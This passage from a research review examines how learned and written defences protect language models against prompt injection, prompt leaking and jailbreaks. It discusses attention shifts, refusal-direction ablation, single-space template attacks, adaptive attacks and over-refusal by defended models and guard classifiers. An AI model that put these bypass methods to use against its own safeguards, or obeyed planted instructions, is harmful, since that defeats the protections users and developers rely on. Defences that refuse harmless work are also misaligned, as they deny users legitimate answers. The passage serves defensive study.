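Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) measured attention more directly in a small case study of written defences. Their paper, *Important You should give me full credits!*, examines students who hide instructions in their answers to get higher marks from an AI grader. On Qwen3-4B, a defence placed before the student's answer reduced attention to the hidden instructions by 54.5%. Two defences placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%.

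The defence before the answer received an attention score of 0.073, and the other two received 0.071 and about 0.090. More attention alone therefore doesn't explain why the early defence worked better, which fits the idea that early text changes how the model processes what follows. But the three defences were also worded differently, and the early one explicitly told the model to treat the student's answer as data. Li and colleagues also averaged over all layers and heads, so the heads that matter most could behave quite differently from the average.

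### Attention to the injected instruction

If DefensiveTokens make the model ignore an injection, they should counteract whatever the injection does to attention. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in undefended models by adding up the attention from the last input token to the user's instruction. In certain heads, this total drops sharply when the data contain an injection, and the attention moves to the injected instruction. Across several kinds of attack, the more successful ones left less attention on the user's instruction.

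The relevant heads were identified by comparing attention on 30 generated sentences with and without a simple injection. A head was kept only if its average attention to the instruction on clean prompts, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average on attacked prompts plus four standard deviations. In Llama3-8B, about 0.3% of the 1,024 heads passed, or roughly three. The focus score is the average attention to the instruction in these heads. On one public dataset, it separated clean from attacked prompts with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 when attention was averaged over every head. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

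These results are correlational, and as with the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B, the shift could result from changes in earlier layers. *IterInject* (2026) provides some causal evidence from Qwen3.5-27B, where blocking attention to the injected text in middle-to-late layers reversed nine of 28 successful attacks (32%), compared with four (14%) for early layers and three (11%) for the last ones. These counts are small, so the difference between layers is uncertain. Most of the attacks still succeeded, perhaps because the injected text could influence the reply through the unblocked layers.

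A simple way to test DefensiveTokens is to measure the focus score while a defended model reads an injection. If the score stays near its normal level, the vectors probably act before or within the attention heads used to compute it. If the score drops as usual and the model still completes the user's task, the protection must come from somewhere else. Chen and colleagues report no measurements of attention or activations, so their results fit both possibilities.

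A soft prompt can at least learn to redirect attention when training rewards it. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, studied attacks that get an application to reveal its hidden system prompt. Developers often add a defensive instruction telling the model to keep the prompt secret. Yang and colleagues measured how the reply's tokens divide their attention between this instruction and the attacker's query:

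defence share = D / (D + A)

D is the average attention to the defensive instruction's tokens, and A is the average attention to the query's tokens. The share tended to be lower in successful attacks, starting with the first token of the reply. The two groups of tokens had similar activations and only slightly different attention scores, but the softmax, which turns scores into weights, magnified the difference.

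Their defence, AREA, places a soft prompt right after the defensive instruction and trains it partly to increase attention to that instruction. Within a single head, the factor (1 − α) cancels out of the defence share, so the soft prompt can't raise the share just by absorbing attention. It has to change the activations that later layers use to compute their scores. Yang and colleagues report that AREA prevents leaks about as well as the strongest existing defences and keeps applications more useful. As with DRO, though, the loss directly rewards the internal change. DefensiveTokens are trained only on the wording of the target answers, so their training may have produced a different solution.

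### Suppressing the injection's features

A prefix that changes the activations on injected text could remove the features that make the text work as an instruction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests that one such feature might be where the model takes the text to come from. It uses probes on a token's activations to read whether the model treats the text as coming from the user or from another source. When the style of a text conflicts with the tags around it, the style has more influence, so the model can give an injection that imitates a user the authority of a user. A defensive prefix might counteract this by increasing the influence of the tags.

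A literature search found no study that tests whether learned prefixes suppress this feature or any other feature of injected text, so the idea that they do is only a hypothesis. A stronger representation of the user's task could also explain the injection's reduced influence, even if the representation of the injected text is unchanged.

*BASIS* (2026) describes two sets of probes that could help separate these possibilities. One set detects whether a prompt contains an injection, and the other predicts whether the injection will succeed. Both use the way individual heads divide their attention. Both signals should weaken if DefensiveTokens suppress the injection early on, but only the second should weaken if the model still detects the injection and doesn't act on it. Researchers would first need to check the probes on defended prompts, because the prefix could shift their readings without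 changing what the model represents about the injection.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) takes runs in which a model obeys an injection and replaces the activation at the last prompt token with the average from runs in which the model resisted. It finds that the signal controlling compliance lies in a linear subspace spanned by a few directions in the residual stream. DefensiveTokens may well move the last token's activation within this subspace, but that wouldn't show how they do it, because either suppressing the injection or strengthening the user's task could produce the same activation at that token.

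Patching at the injected text would be more informative. Researchers could copy the activations at those positions from a defended run into an undefended one, while blocking any direct route from the prefix to the reply. If the model then ignored the injection, the vectors must have changed how the model represents the text. Untrained vectors would be a suitable control because they are nearly as large as the trained ones. A positive result would not show what triggers the change. The trigger might be any instruction in the data, or only the instruction's position and wording, as with the fine-tuned defences in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*.

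## The view that learned defences respond to surface cues

An injection is harmful because someone other than the user is trying to direct the model. A defence can stop almost every injection in a test without detecting this, by responding to surface cues. A surface cue is a feature, such as the position of a sentence, a single word or a piece of formatting, that separates attacks from normal inputs in the training data but isn't what makes the attacks harmful.

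Training can favour these cues because they are easy to compute and predict the label well. Suppose half of the training prompts contain an attack, and a command in the last sentence always marks one. Checking the last sentence then gives one full bit of information about the label. A judgement about the writer's intent that is right 90% of the time gives less:

1 − H(0.1) = 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

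H is the entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains after the judgement. A model that has learned to check the last sentence gains little from getting better at judging intent.

### Fine-tuned models that skip the second question

The main evidence comes from *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, a January 2026 study that tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on only harmless prompts, before and after fine-tuning with either StruQ or SecAlign. SecAlign uses pairs of replies to train the model to prefer the one that follows the user's instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction.

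To test the effect of position, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and scored the answers separately. The table shows the share of questions each model left unanswered on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on MMLU.

| Model | GPQA, first | GPQA, second | MMLU, first | MMLU, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 14% | 66% | 6% | 90% |
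| Llama-3, SecAlign | 4% | 50% | 3.5% | 34% |
| Mistral, undefended | 24% | 16% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 14% | 34% | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 6% | 74% | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The researchers counted a reply as a refusal whenever they couldn't extract an answer from it, so a model that answered the first question and then stopped would count as refusing the second. Fine-tuning on examples with one task each might teach a model to stop after one answer, whether or not the examples contain attacks. Comparing the defended model with a control fine-tuned on the same examples without the injections would show how much of the effect comes from the defence.

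Another problem with the Llama prompts is that they put the second question in the field that these defences treat as untrusted data. The model may have skipped the question because of its field rather than its position. Mistral's prompts are a cleaner test of position because they put both questions in the same field, and the SecAlign version of Mistral still left 89.6% of the second MMLU questions unanswered.

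The paper is inconsistent about whether the undefended models received pairs of questions or single ones. A follow-up with five questions per prompt settles this for Mistral. The undefended model answered at a steady rate across all five positions, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

### Trigger words and lost accuracy

The study's second test used 113 harmless prompts, each containing three "trigger words" common in attacks. According to the abstract, a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. Increases of 40 to 50 points occurred only in two guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts before they reach the chat model. ProtectAIv2 rejected 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts and 53.9% of those with trigger words, and LakeraGuard rejected 9.1% and 58.5%. For the fine-tuned chat models, the rejection rate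 on trigger prompts ranged from 3 points lower to 12 points higher than for their undefended versions. These models only classified each prompt as an injection or not, so the test doesn't show that they would have refused to answer.

The two sets of prompts differ in more than the trigger words, so the researchers also deleted those words and retested the prompts. ProtectAIv2's rejections fell by 30 points, which was most of the original increase, but LakeraGuard's fell by only 11. Something else about the prompts must have caused most of LakeraGuard's rejections. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) uses a better-controlled design to study a related shortcut in nine guard models. It inserts a refusal-like sentence into a harmful reply, leaves everything else unchanged, and uses other inserted sentences as controls.

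The third finding is a loss of accuracy, which the paper attributes to topics missing from the defences' training data. The abstract reports a loss of up to 40%, but the reported averages over three exam benchmarks fell by 9 to 19 percentage points. For three of the four defended models, these averages match the combined results for first and second questions in the two-question test, so they seem to include the second questions that the models left blank. On first questions alone, the average loss is 3 to 7 points, so there is much less evidence for a separate problem with unfamiliar topics.

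### From fine-tuned weights to learned prefixes

None of these defences is a prefix, but DefensiveTokens are trained with StruQ's loss and data, so they could well learn the same cues. A prefix is probably worse than fine-tuning at learning to detect particular strings, but it may work without doing so if it only activates the model's existing ability to treat commands as data. Because the training targets are ordinary answers, a model that relied on a cue would leave out content instead of refusing.

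Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, tested directly for missing content. In one example, the user asks for a list of the universities in a text, and someone has planted a question in the text about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the planted question answers "California". A model that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and a model that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The benchmark has 1,168 such cases, covering extraction, counting, translation and editing.

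| Model | Obeyed | Ignored | Treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, undefended | 32.2% | 18.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DefensiveTokens | 3.1% | 56.5% | 31.8% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because a reply can both answer the planted question and treat it as data, or do neither. With DefensiveTokens, the models answered almost none of the planted questions, but mostly because the tokens made them leave the questions out of their replies, even when the user's task required including them. An attack success rate doesn't show this, since ignoring a planted question and translating it both count as a successful defence.

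The protection DefensiveTokens give Llama doesn't depend on the attack coming last. About a third of the planted questions came at the end of the text. Llama answered about 22 planted questions in total, so even if none of these came at the end, it answered fewer than 3% of the rest. The protection also doesn't seem to depend much on stock attack phrases, since Llama answered at most 6% of the 388 questions without one. This evidence is weaker, because undefended models also tend to answer such questions less often than questions with a stock phrase.

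The vectors may instead respond to any question or command in the data. In a task such as translation, that would still be a surface cue, because the question or command belongs in the output no matter who wrote it. However, the vectors may have learned exactly what their training rewarded. For an attacked example, the target was the undefended model's answer to the clean input, so leaving out the injected text was always correct.

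Training can teach a finer distinction, at least when it changes the weights. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model further on examples where treating the planted text as data was better than ignoring it. On editing, which they had left out of this training, the share of ignored text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the model still obeyed less than 1% of the planted questions. They didn't try this with DefensiveTokens, so it is unclear whether training only five vectors can teach the same distinction.

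### Rewording, translation and distance

If a defence relies on surface cues, its protection should change when the prompt's wording, language or order changes but its meaning doesn't. No published study seems to have tested a learned prefix against all three changes. The closest evidence comes from written prompts and from models without an added defence.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the purpose, clarity and wording of system prompts for 13 models. They separated a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, d′, from its reluctance to refuse, c:

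d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. The average c was 0.553 for prompts that emphasized answering and 0.302 for prompts that emphasized refusing. With d′ fixed at 2.4, a typical value in the study, lowering c by that amount raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4.0% to 6.7% for safe ones. The type of prompt affected d′ much less, and less consistently. The three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests each per prompt, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open models.

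Written prompts seem to leave the model's way of telling harmful requests from harmless ones mostly unchanged, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. If the model relies partly on wording to do this, a written defence will have the same weakness, and so will any learned prefix that only strengthens refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) suggests that models often do rely on wording. The paper tests versions of refused harmful English prompts with different wording, languages and details. For 87% to 93% of the refused prompts, at least one version got an unsafe answer from the Apertus, Llama and Olmo models. The figure was 62% for Gemma, 27% for gpt-oss and 18% for Qwen3.5. These figures are much higher than the failure rate of a single rewording, because a prompt counts as broken if any of its many versions worked.

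The location of an injected instruction also matters. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger fine-tuned model, on injections that call for immediate action and injections that wait for a later user message. The model resisted all the immediate ones, but the delayed ones succeeded in 11.8% of cases. By the time a delayed injection took effect, it had moved from the data field to the conversation history. The defence may respond to the field an instruction is in rather than to where it originally came from.

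A change in position can also weaken a defence that does not rely on surface cues. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), safety system prompts worked well in short contexts, but with enough text between the prompt and the attack, they did worse than no system prompt. Interventions applied at every token position remained effective. The paper hypothesises that the model attends less to a distant prompt. A learned prefix also sits at the beginning, so a test that moves an attack further into a document would need to distinguish this loss of attention from reliance on a position cue.

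### One space after the chat template

An even smaller change, adding one space to the end of the chat template just before the model's reply, disrupted ordinary refusals in several older open models. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The table gives the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase, a measure that agreed with a manual check of harmfulness on 74 of 80 replies.

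| Model | Normal template | With one space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |

They explain the effect through tokenization. In ordinary text, the tokenizer usually merges a space with the word that follows, so a separate space token is rare. When one did appear in a sample of web text, a number followed it more than 90% of the time for most of the tokenizers they examined. A model given a lone space may therefore begin a numbered list, and a reply that begins as a list tends to go on to answer the request. Vicuna never started a reply with a number under the normal template, but it did so for 82% of requests when a space was added.

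Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary examples with a space before each reply. Adding a space then defeated refusal on 23% of requests, compared with 99% after the same training without the spaces. Punctuation marks still defeated refusal, so the training had reduced the effect of one cue without removing the general weakness.

These results are best treated as historical, because Llama-2 and Llama-3 already resisted the added space and there seems to be no retest on the newest models. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports a related dependence on templates in slightly later models. It compares methods for restoring safety after an attacker has fine-tuned it away. With one method, SSRD, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 3.1% of the time when the defender's template matched the attacker's and 46.3% when it didn't. The paper's own method kept the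 rate between 2.1% and 2.4% whichever template the attacker had used, provided the defender used the model's standard one. This kind of fragility therefore depends on how developers train the defence.

Chen and colleagues trained DefensiveTokens with each model's standard markers for the system, user and assistant turns. Running the same vectors with altered markers would take little compute and show whether the vectors depend on the format.

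### Prompt-based defences under adaptive attack

A defence can seem to work until attackers try something new. The tuned prompt, for example, improved Llama-2's responses to plain requests but made it more vulnerable to adversarial suffixes. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for such weaknesses by optimizing the attack with the defence in place. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences this way and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

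Two of these defences were written prompts against injections. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted data so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the data. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO, the optimized string against jailbreaks, failed on 96% to 98% of attempts, but on at most 20% in Zhou and colleagues' own adaptive tests on Vicuna-13B. The evaluations differ in other ways besides the attacks, but the gap suggests that the earlier attackers hadn't searched hard enough.

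Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied how long written defences last. They hid three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, and had an automated attacker make ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, the attacker had not extracted all three secrets under any of the written defences. A list of security rules failed at round 49, delimiters around the user's input at round 84, a stated order of priority at round 247, and rules at both ends of the prompt at round 277. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells tools for testing such systems, and the paper recommends those tools. With all the defences combined except the output filter, 5,000 attempts produced only minor leaks, which goes against the paper's conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually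 broke.

The attack scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped. This would make sense if the defence relied on surface cues, because an attacker would gain nothing until they avoided the right one. In one case, the model blocked a request that used a common name for its hidden instructions but leaked part of them when the attacker used a near synonym. The model seems to have responded to a surface cue, although some tested configurations included a fixed filter for suspicious phrases, which may have blocked the first request. A simpler possible explanation for the jump is that the scoring gives most of its points for complete secrets, so one successful reply can raise the score from almost nothing to 0.9.

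Adapting an attack even slightly can undo much of the protection a written defence provides. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) examines models that report the verdict of a separate logic program. A system prompt telling the model to trust the verdict and distrust any attached notes reduced the success rate of injected notes from 61% to 14%. Two new notes were then aimed at this prompt. One raised the rate to 43% and the other to only 22%, so the defence's strength depended on the argument it faced.

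Fine-tuned defences also failed against Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a fixed set of attacks. Failure on this scale may be avoidable, though. *SecOPD* (2026) reports a defence that reduces the success of the strongest adaptive attack about tenfold compared with the best earlier method. It gives the model feedback on each token of its reply instead of on the reply as a whole. Its training examples were simple, so narrow data doesn't necessarily produce a brittle defence.

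### Evidence from a successful attack

These failures do not by themselves show that the defences had learned surface cues, because a strong enough attack can also defeat a genuine refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses any request with a refusal score above 0, and a harmful request scores 4. An attack that lowers the score by 5 succeeds against the undefended model. A defence that adds 3 to the score of every harmful request stops this attack, but an attack that lowers the score by 8 still succeeds. A defence that adds 3 only when it detects a certain phrase also stops the original attack, until the attacker removes the phrase. Both defences could end up with an attack success rate near 100%.

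The success rate alone therefore provides little evidence about the mechanism. Suppose strong attackers break 98% of defences that rely on surface cues and 90% of those that don't. If both kinds were equally likely to begin with, a successful attack raises the probability that the defence relies on a surface cue from 50% to only 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90), or 52%. It is realistic to assume that strong attackers break almost everything, since Nasr and colleagues defeated filters, written prompts and retrained models. For the same reason, GCG's success against DefensiveTokens in about half of attempts doesn't show that the vectors rely on a surface cue.

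The changes an attacker had to make are more informative. If an attack that worked on the undefended model works again once one phrase is removed from it, the defence probably relied on that phrase. If the attacker needs a stronger attack whatever the wording, the defence has probably made refusal harder to overcome. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the prompting defences, so attackers apparently didn't need a new style to avoid a cue, though their attacks could have lacked the relevant cues from the start. One successful injection against Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's task, which doesn't rule out such a step, so here the defence failed because its instruction was incomplete.

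## Do these prompts act through a single refusal direction?

A result from Arditi and colleagues suggests that defensive prompts don't always work by pushing activations along the refusal direction. A prompt that works this way should stop working once researchers remove that direction. After the team removed it from Llama-2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 22.6% with Llama-2's default safety prompt.

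Ablation removes the activation's component along the refusal direction r̂, with or without a safety prompt. Suppose r̂ is the first axis, and the activation is (5, 1) for a request alone and (8, 4) with the safety prompt. Ablation leaves (0, 1) and (0, 4). Any effect the prompt still has on the reply must come from the second axis.

This result shows that, in this model, the prompt can protect without the refusal direction. In the intact model, the prompt could still push along that direction and others at once, and ablation would then remove only part of its effect. It is hard to measure what the prompt adds to an intact Llama-2, because the model already refuses almost every plain harmful request.

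In Qwen 7B, the same safety prompt reduced attack success only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Arditi and colleagues then tested 12 system prompts on both models. Attack success averaged 30.0% in Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% in Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. So the effect in Llama-2 isn't limited to its default prompt, though it depends heavily on the wording.

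The Qwen result is consistent with the single-direction account, but it could also occur if the safety prompt had little effect on Qwen to begin with. Written reminders also did little for Mistral and Vicuna, whose refusal directions were intact. Ablation also changes the activations on the safety prompt's own tokens, so it could interfere with how the model processes the prompt. To attribute the loss of protection to the refusal direction, researchers would need to know how much the prompt helps Qwen under attack without ablation.

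All of these prompts were written by hand. No published study seems to have run the same test on DRO, PAT or any other learned prefix, so the evidence about learned prefixes is indirect.

### Why the prompt still worked in Llama-2

At least three explanations are possible. The prompt may activate a second refusal mechanism. The model may simply follow the prompt, as it would follow an instruction to answer in French. Or the ablation may have removed only part of the refusal signal, and the prompt may strengthen what remains.

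Incomplete removal could happen if r̂ points slightly away from the direction the model actually uses. Let u be that direction, at an angle θ to r̂. Ablating r̂ leaves a share of any signal along u:

1 − cos² θ

If cos θ = 0.8, ablation leaves 0.36 of the signal along u. Suppose the model refuses when this signal is above 4, and a harmful request produces a signal of 10. Ablation reduces it to 3.6, so the model complies. If a safety prompt raises the original signal to 15, ablation leaves 5.4 and the model refuses. The prompt still causes refusal after ablation, even though the model in this example has only one refusal mechanism.

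The refusal direction r̂ is probably imprecise. *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) argues that it also picks up syntax and features of the task, and that this contamination causes some of the damage ablation does to a model's other abilities.

Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, measured how much refusal remains after removing one direction or several. The method fits a nonlinear classifier f to the activations of n harmful and harmless requests, then finds the directions along which its output changes fastest. These are the leading eigenvectors of

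M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The table gives attack success on harmful requests without a jailbreak. The second column uses the ordinary difference in means, and the last three use the new method. The edit removes the first direction fully and the others only partly.

| Model | Unedited | Difference in means | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
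| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction barely affected the two largest Qwen3 models. Removing three or five had more effect, and this wasn't just the result of damaging the models, because removing up to ten random directions had no effect. Size alone probably doesn't explain why one direction wasn't enough, since Arditi and colleagues found single directions that worked in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer, which may give them more chances to return to refusing, but the two smaller ones do this too.

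The extra directions don't look like separate refusal mechanisms. When Winninger added each direction to the activations of Qwen3 8B on harmless requests, only the first reliably caused refusals. The second caused some before the output turned to nonsense, and the third and fourth did almost nothing. Ablation was also much less effective when it left out the first direction. The others may be remnants of the main signal, which would favour incomplete removal as the explanation, though Winninger warns that an implementation mistake could also explain the asymmetry.

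Researchers would learn nothing about a defensive prompt by running Arditi and colleagues' Llama-2 test on a model like Qwen3 8B. Even without a defensive prompt, the model keeps refusing after they ablate a single refusal direction, so they would first have to remove enough directions to make it comply.

### Following an instruction to refuse

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the instruction-following explanation in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they derived up to five directions from harmful and harmless queries and ablated them in the middle third of the layers. They counted the ablation as successful when the reply was coherent and didn't refuse.

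They did this with 50 queries in each of four conditions:

- harmful queries alone
- harmful queries with an instruction to refuse all harmful requests
- harmful queries with an instruction to refuse every request
- harmless queries with an instruction to refuse every request

Removing a single direction stopped refusals in the first two conditions, but didn't reliably stop them when the instruction was to refuse everything. Wang and colleagues also derived directions from pairs of refusing and agreeing replies to the same harmless question, but even five of these directions didn't reliably control the blanket refusals.

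A model can therefore refuse on instruction without relying entirely on the usual refusal direction. However, the safety instruction in the second condition stopped working after the ablation, whereas the safety prompt in Llama-2 still worked. This may be because the instruction is conditional. To refuse only harmful requests, the model needs some sign that a request is harmful, and the direction that Wang and colleagues removed may carry much of that information. The model doesn't need it to follow an instruction to refuse everything. If so, Llama-2 must have kept enough information about harm in other directions to apply its safety prompt. The difference could also come from the wording, given how much the 12 prompts varied in Llama-2.

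Ordinary instructions can also reduce refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the model refuses hazardous multiple-choice questions much less often when it is required to answer with a letter. Refusal seems to compete with the other instructions in the prompt, so a prefix could increase refusals by weakening the effect of those instructions, without strengthening the refusal signal.

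### Different kinds of refusal

Models can refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a question is too vague or asks for something they can't do, like playing a song. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees).

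Adding almost any of the directions had the same main effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusals. A direction derived from questions that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it isn't human, and one derived from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion.

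A defensive prefix could shift a model's activations along any of these directions and achieve the same attack success rate. The wording of the refusals might hint at which one. If refusals under PAT's prefix cited confusion instead of safety, that would be evidence against the prefix strengthening the model's usual response to harm. The evidence would be weak, though, because PAT's training rewards particular refusal phrases whatever mechanism produces them.

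Ablation gave a less uniform result than addition. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that called for a non-safety refusal. Yet in a pooled test on harmful prompts that the models had refused, removing the same direction eliminated only 2% of refusals in Gemma, 14% in Llama and 13% in Qwen. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the near disappearance of safety refusals, even if the pool also contained other kinds of refusal.

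In the same pooled test, removing a single direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. How much refusal remains after an ablation therefore depends on which prompts the researchers used to find the direction. A result like the one in Llama-2 can't count as evidence of a second mechanism until it has been repeated with a direction built from a broader mix of prompts.

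### Concept cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. Their loss rewards directions that stop refusals when removed, cause them when added, and otherwise change little. Arditi and colleagues used much the same criteria to choose among candidate directions.

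They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone of dimension N contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular unit vectors and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. Training draws random directions from the cone and applies the loss to each, so that every direction in it should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The worst directions in a cone became less effective as the dimension increased, though larger Qwen models supported more dimensions.

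This is compatible with the finding that removing one direction can stop refusal, because the effects of b₁ and b₂ may add up. Suppose the model refuses when the components along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 8, and a harmful request has a component of 6 along each. The total is 12, so the model refuses. Removing either direction leaves 6, and the model complies. Adding 9 along either direction makes it refuse a harmless request that starts at zero. Both directions would pass the usual tests, even though neither is enough to keep the model refusing the harmful request once the other is removed.

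A safety prompt that adds 3 along b₂ would make this model refuse again after b₁ is removed, because the total becomes 9. This could also explain the behavior of Llama-2. The prompt would only need to make a second contribution to the same total, rather than use a second mechanism that can cause refusal at normal strength.

Two perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Ablating one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers may compute the second component from the first. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one at every layer leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other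 unchanged.

Even with a penalty that enforced this condition, the search found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each was less effective than the last, but all did much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together increased attack success, and removing four increased it beyond the result for the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement. This is fairly strong evidence that the independent directions carry different parts of refusal.

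These results call for caution because Wollschläger and colleagues enforced independence only at the last token and trained every direction on the same target replies. They had produced those replies by steering with the difference in means. Training on more varied replies might produce more distinct directions, or might show that some of these directions are variants of one mechanism.

An adversarial suffix can also affect a refusal direction other than the standard one. Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards suppressing the first independent direction. The resulting suffixes greatly reduced the activation's similarity to that direction and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary GCG suffixes work this way, because its loss rewarded the suppression.

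Measuring r̂ · x is therefore not enough to determine how a learned prefix affects refusal. A prefix could raise refusal along an independent direction and leave r̂ · x almost unchanged, so someone who measured only r̂ · x would wrongly conclude that the prefix doesn't affect refusal. A large change in r̂ · x could also accompany an equally large change along an unmeasured direction.

### Several directions without a single point of failure

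*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) defines a model as fail-open if suppressing one part of its refusal mechanism is enough to make it comply. By this definition, standard models are fail-open even if they have several refusal directions. In four models, removing the difference-in-means direction sharply increased harmful answers. Six kinds of jailbreak also reduced the activations' similarity to that direction, by up to 83%.

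Coalson and Hong retrained models in ten rounds so that the models would keep refusing when one direction fails. In each round, they searched for a direction whose removal stops refusal, ablated it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without them. A second loss term kept the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. In Llama3-8B, this reduced the average success rate of the six jailbreaks from 10.9% to 0.5%. The model still answered 92% of the XSTest prompts, down from 98%.

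When they added each of this model's ten directions to harmless requests, five reduced the model's answer rate to below 80%, and three reduced it to below 10%. When they removed all ten together, attack success on harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. For comparison, they trained a version by removing only the newest direction in each round. Removing that version's ten directions raised attack success from 0% to 97%.

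The comparison version shows that having several directions isn't enough to make refusal robust. It also had five directions that could cause refusal when added, but they depended on each other, much like b₁ and b₂ in the earlier example. Finding that a defensive prefix moves activations along several refusal directions would therefore not show that the prefix makes refusal harder to disable.

The GCG jailbreak weakened each of the first five directions by only 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. Coalson and Hong conclude that the attacks fail because some directions always stay active enough to cause a refusal.

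This explanation doesn't fit well with their own ablation. Removing all ten directions completely has almost no effect, so the model doesn't need any of them to refuse plain harmful requests, and something outside them must be sufficient. The last five directions found are barely active on any of the prompts, which also suggests that the search had stopped finding the mechanism that matters. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to encode refusal nonlinearly, in a form that no set of directions captures. The last round also directly trained the model to refuse with all ten directions removed, so the 1% is evidence that this training worked on new requests, not that chat models can normally refuse without these directions.

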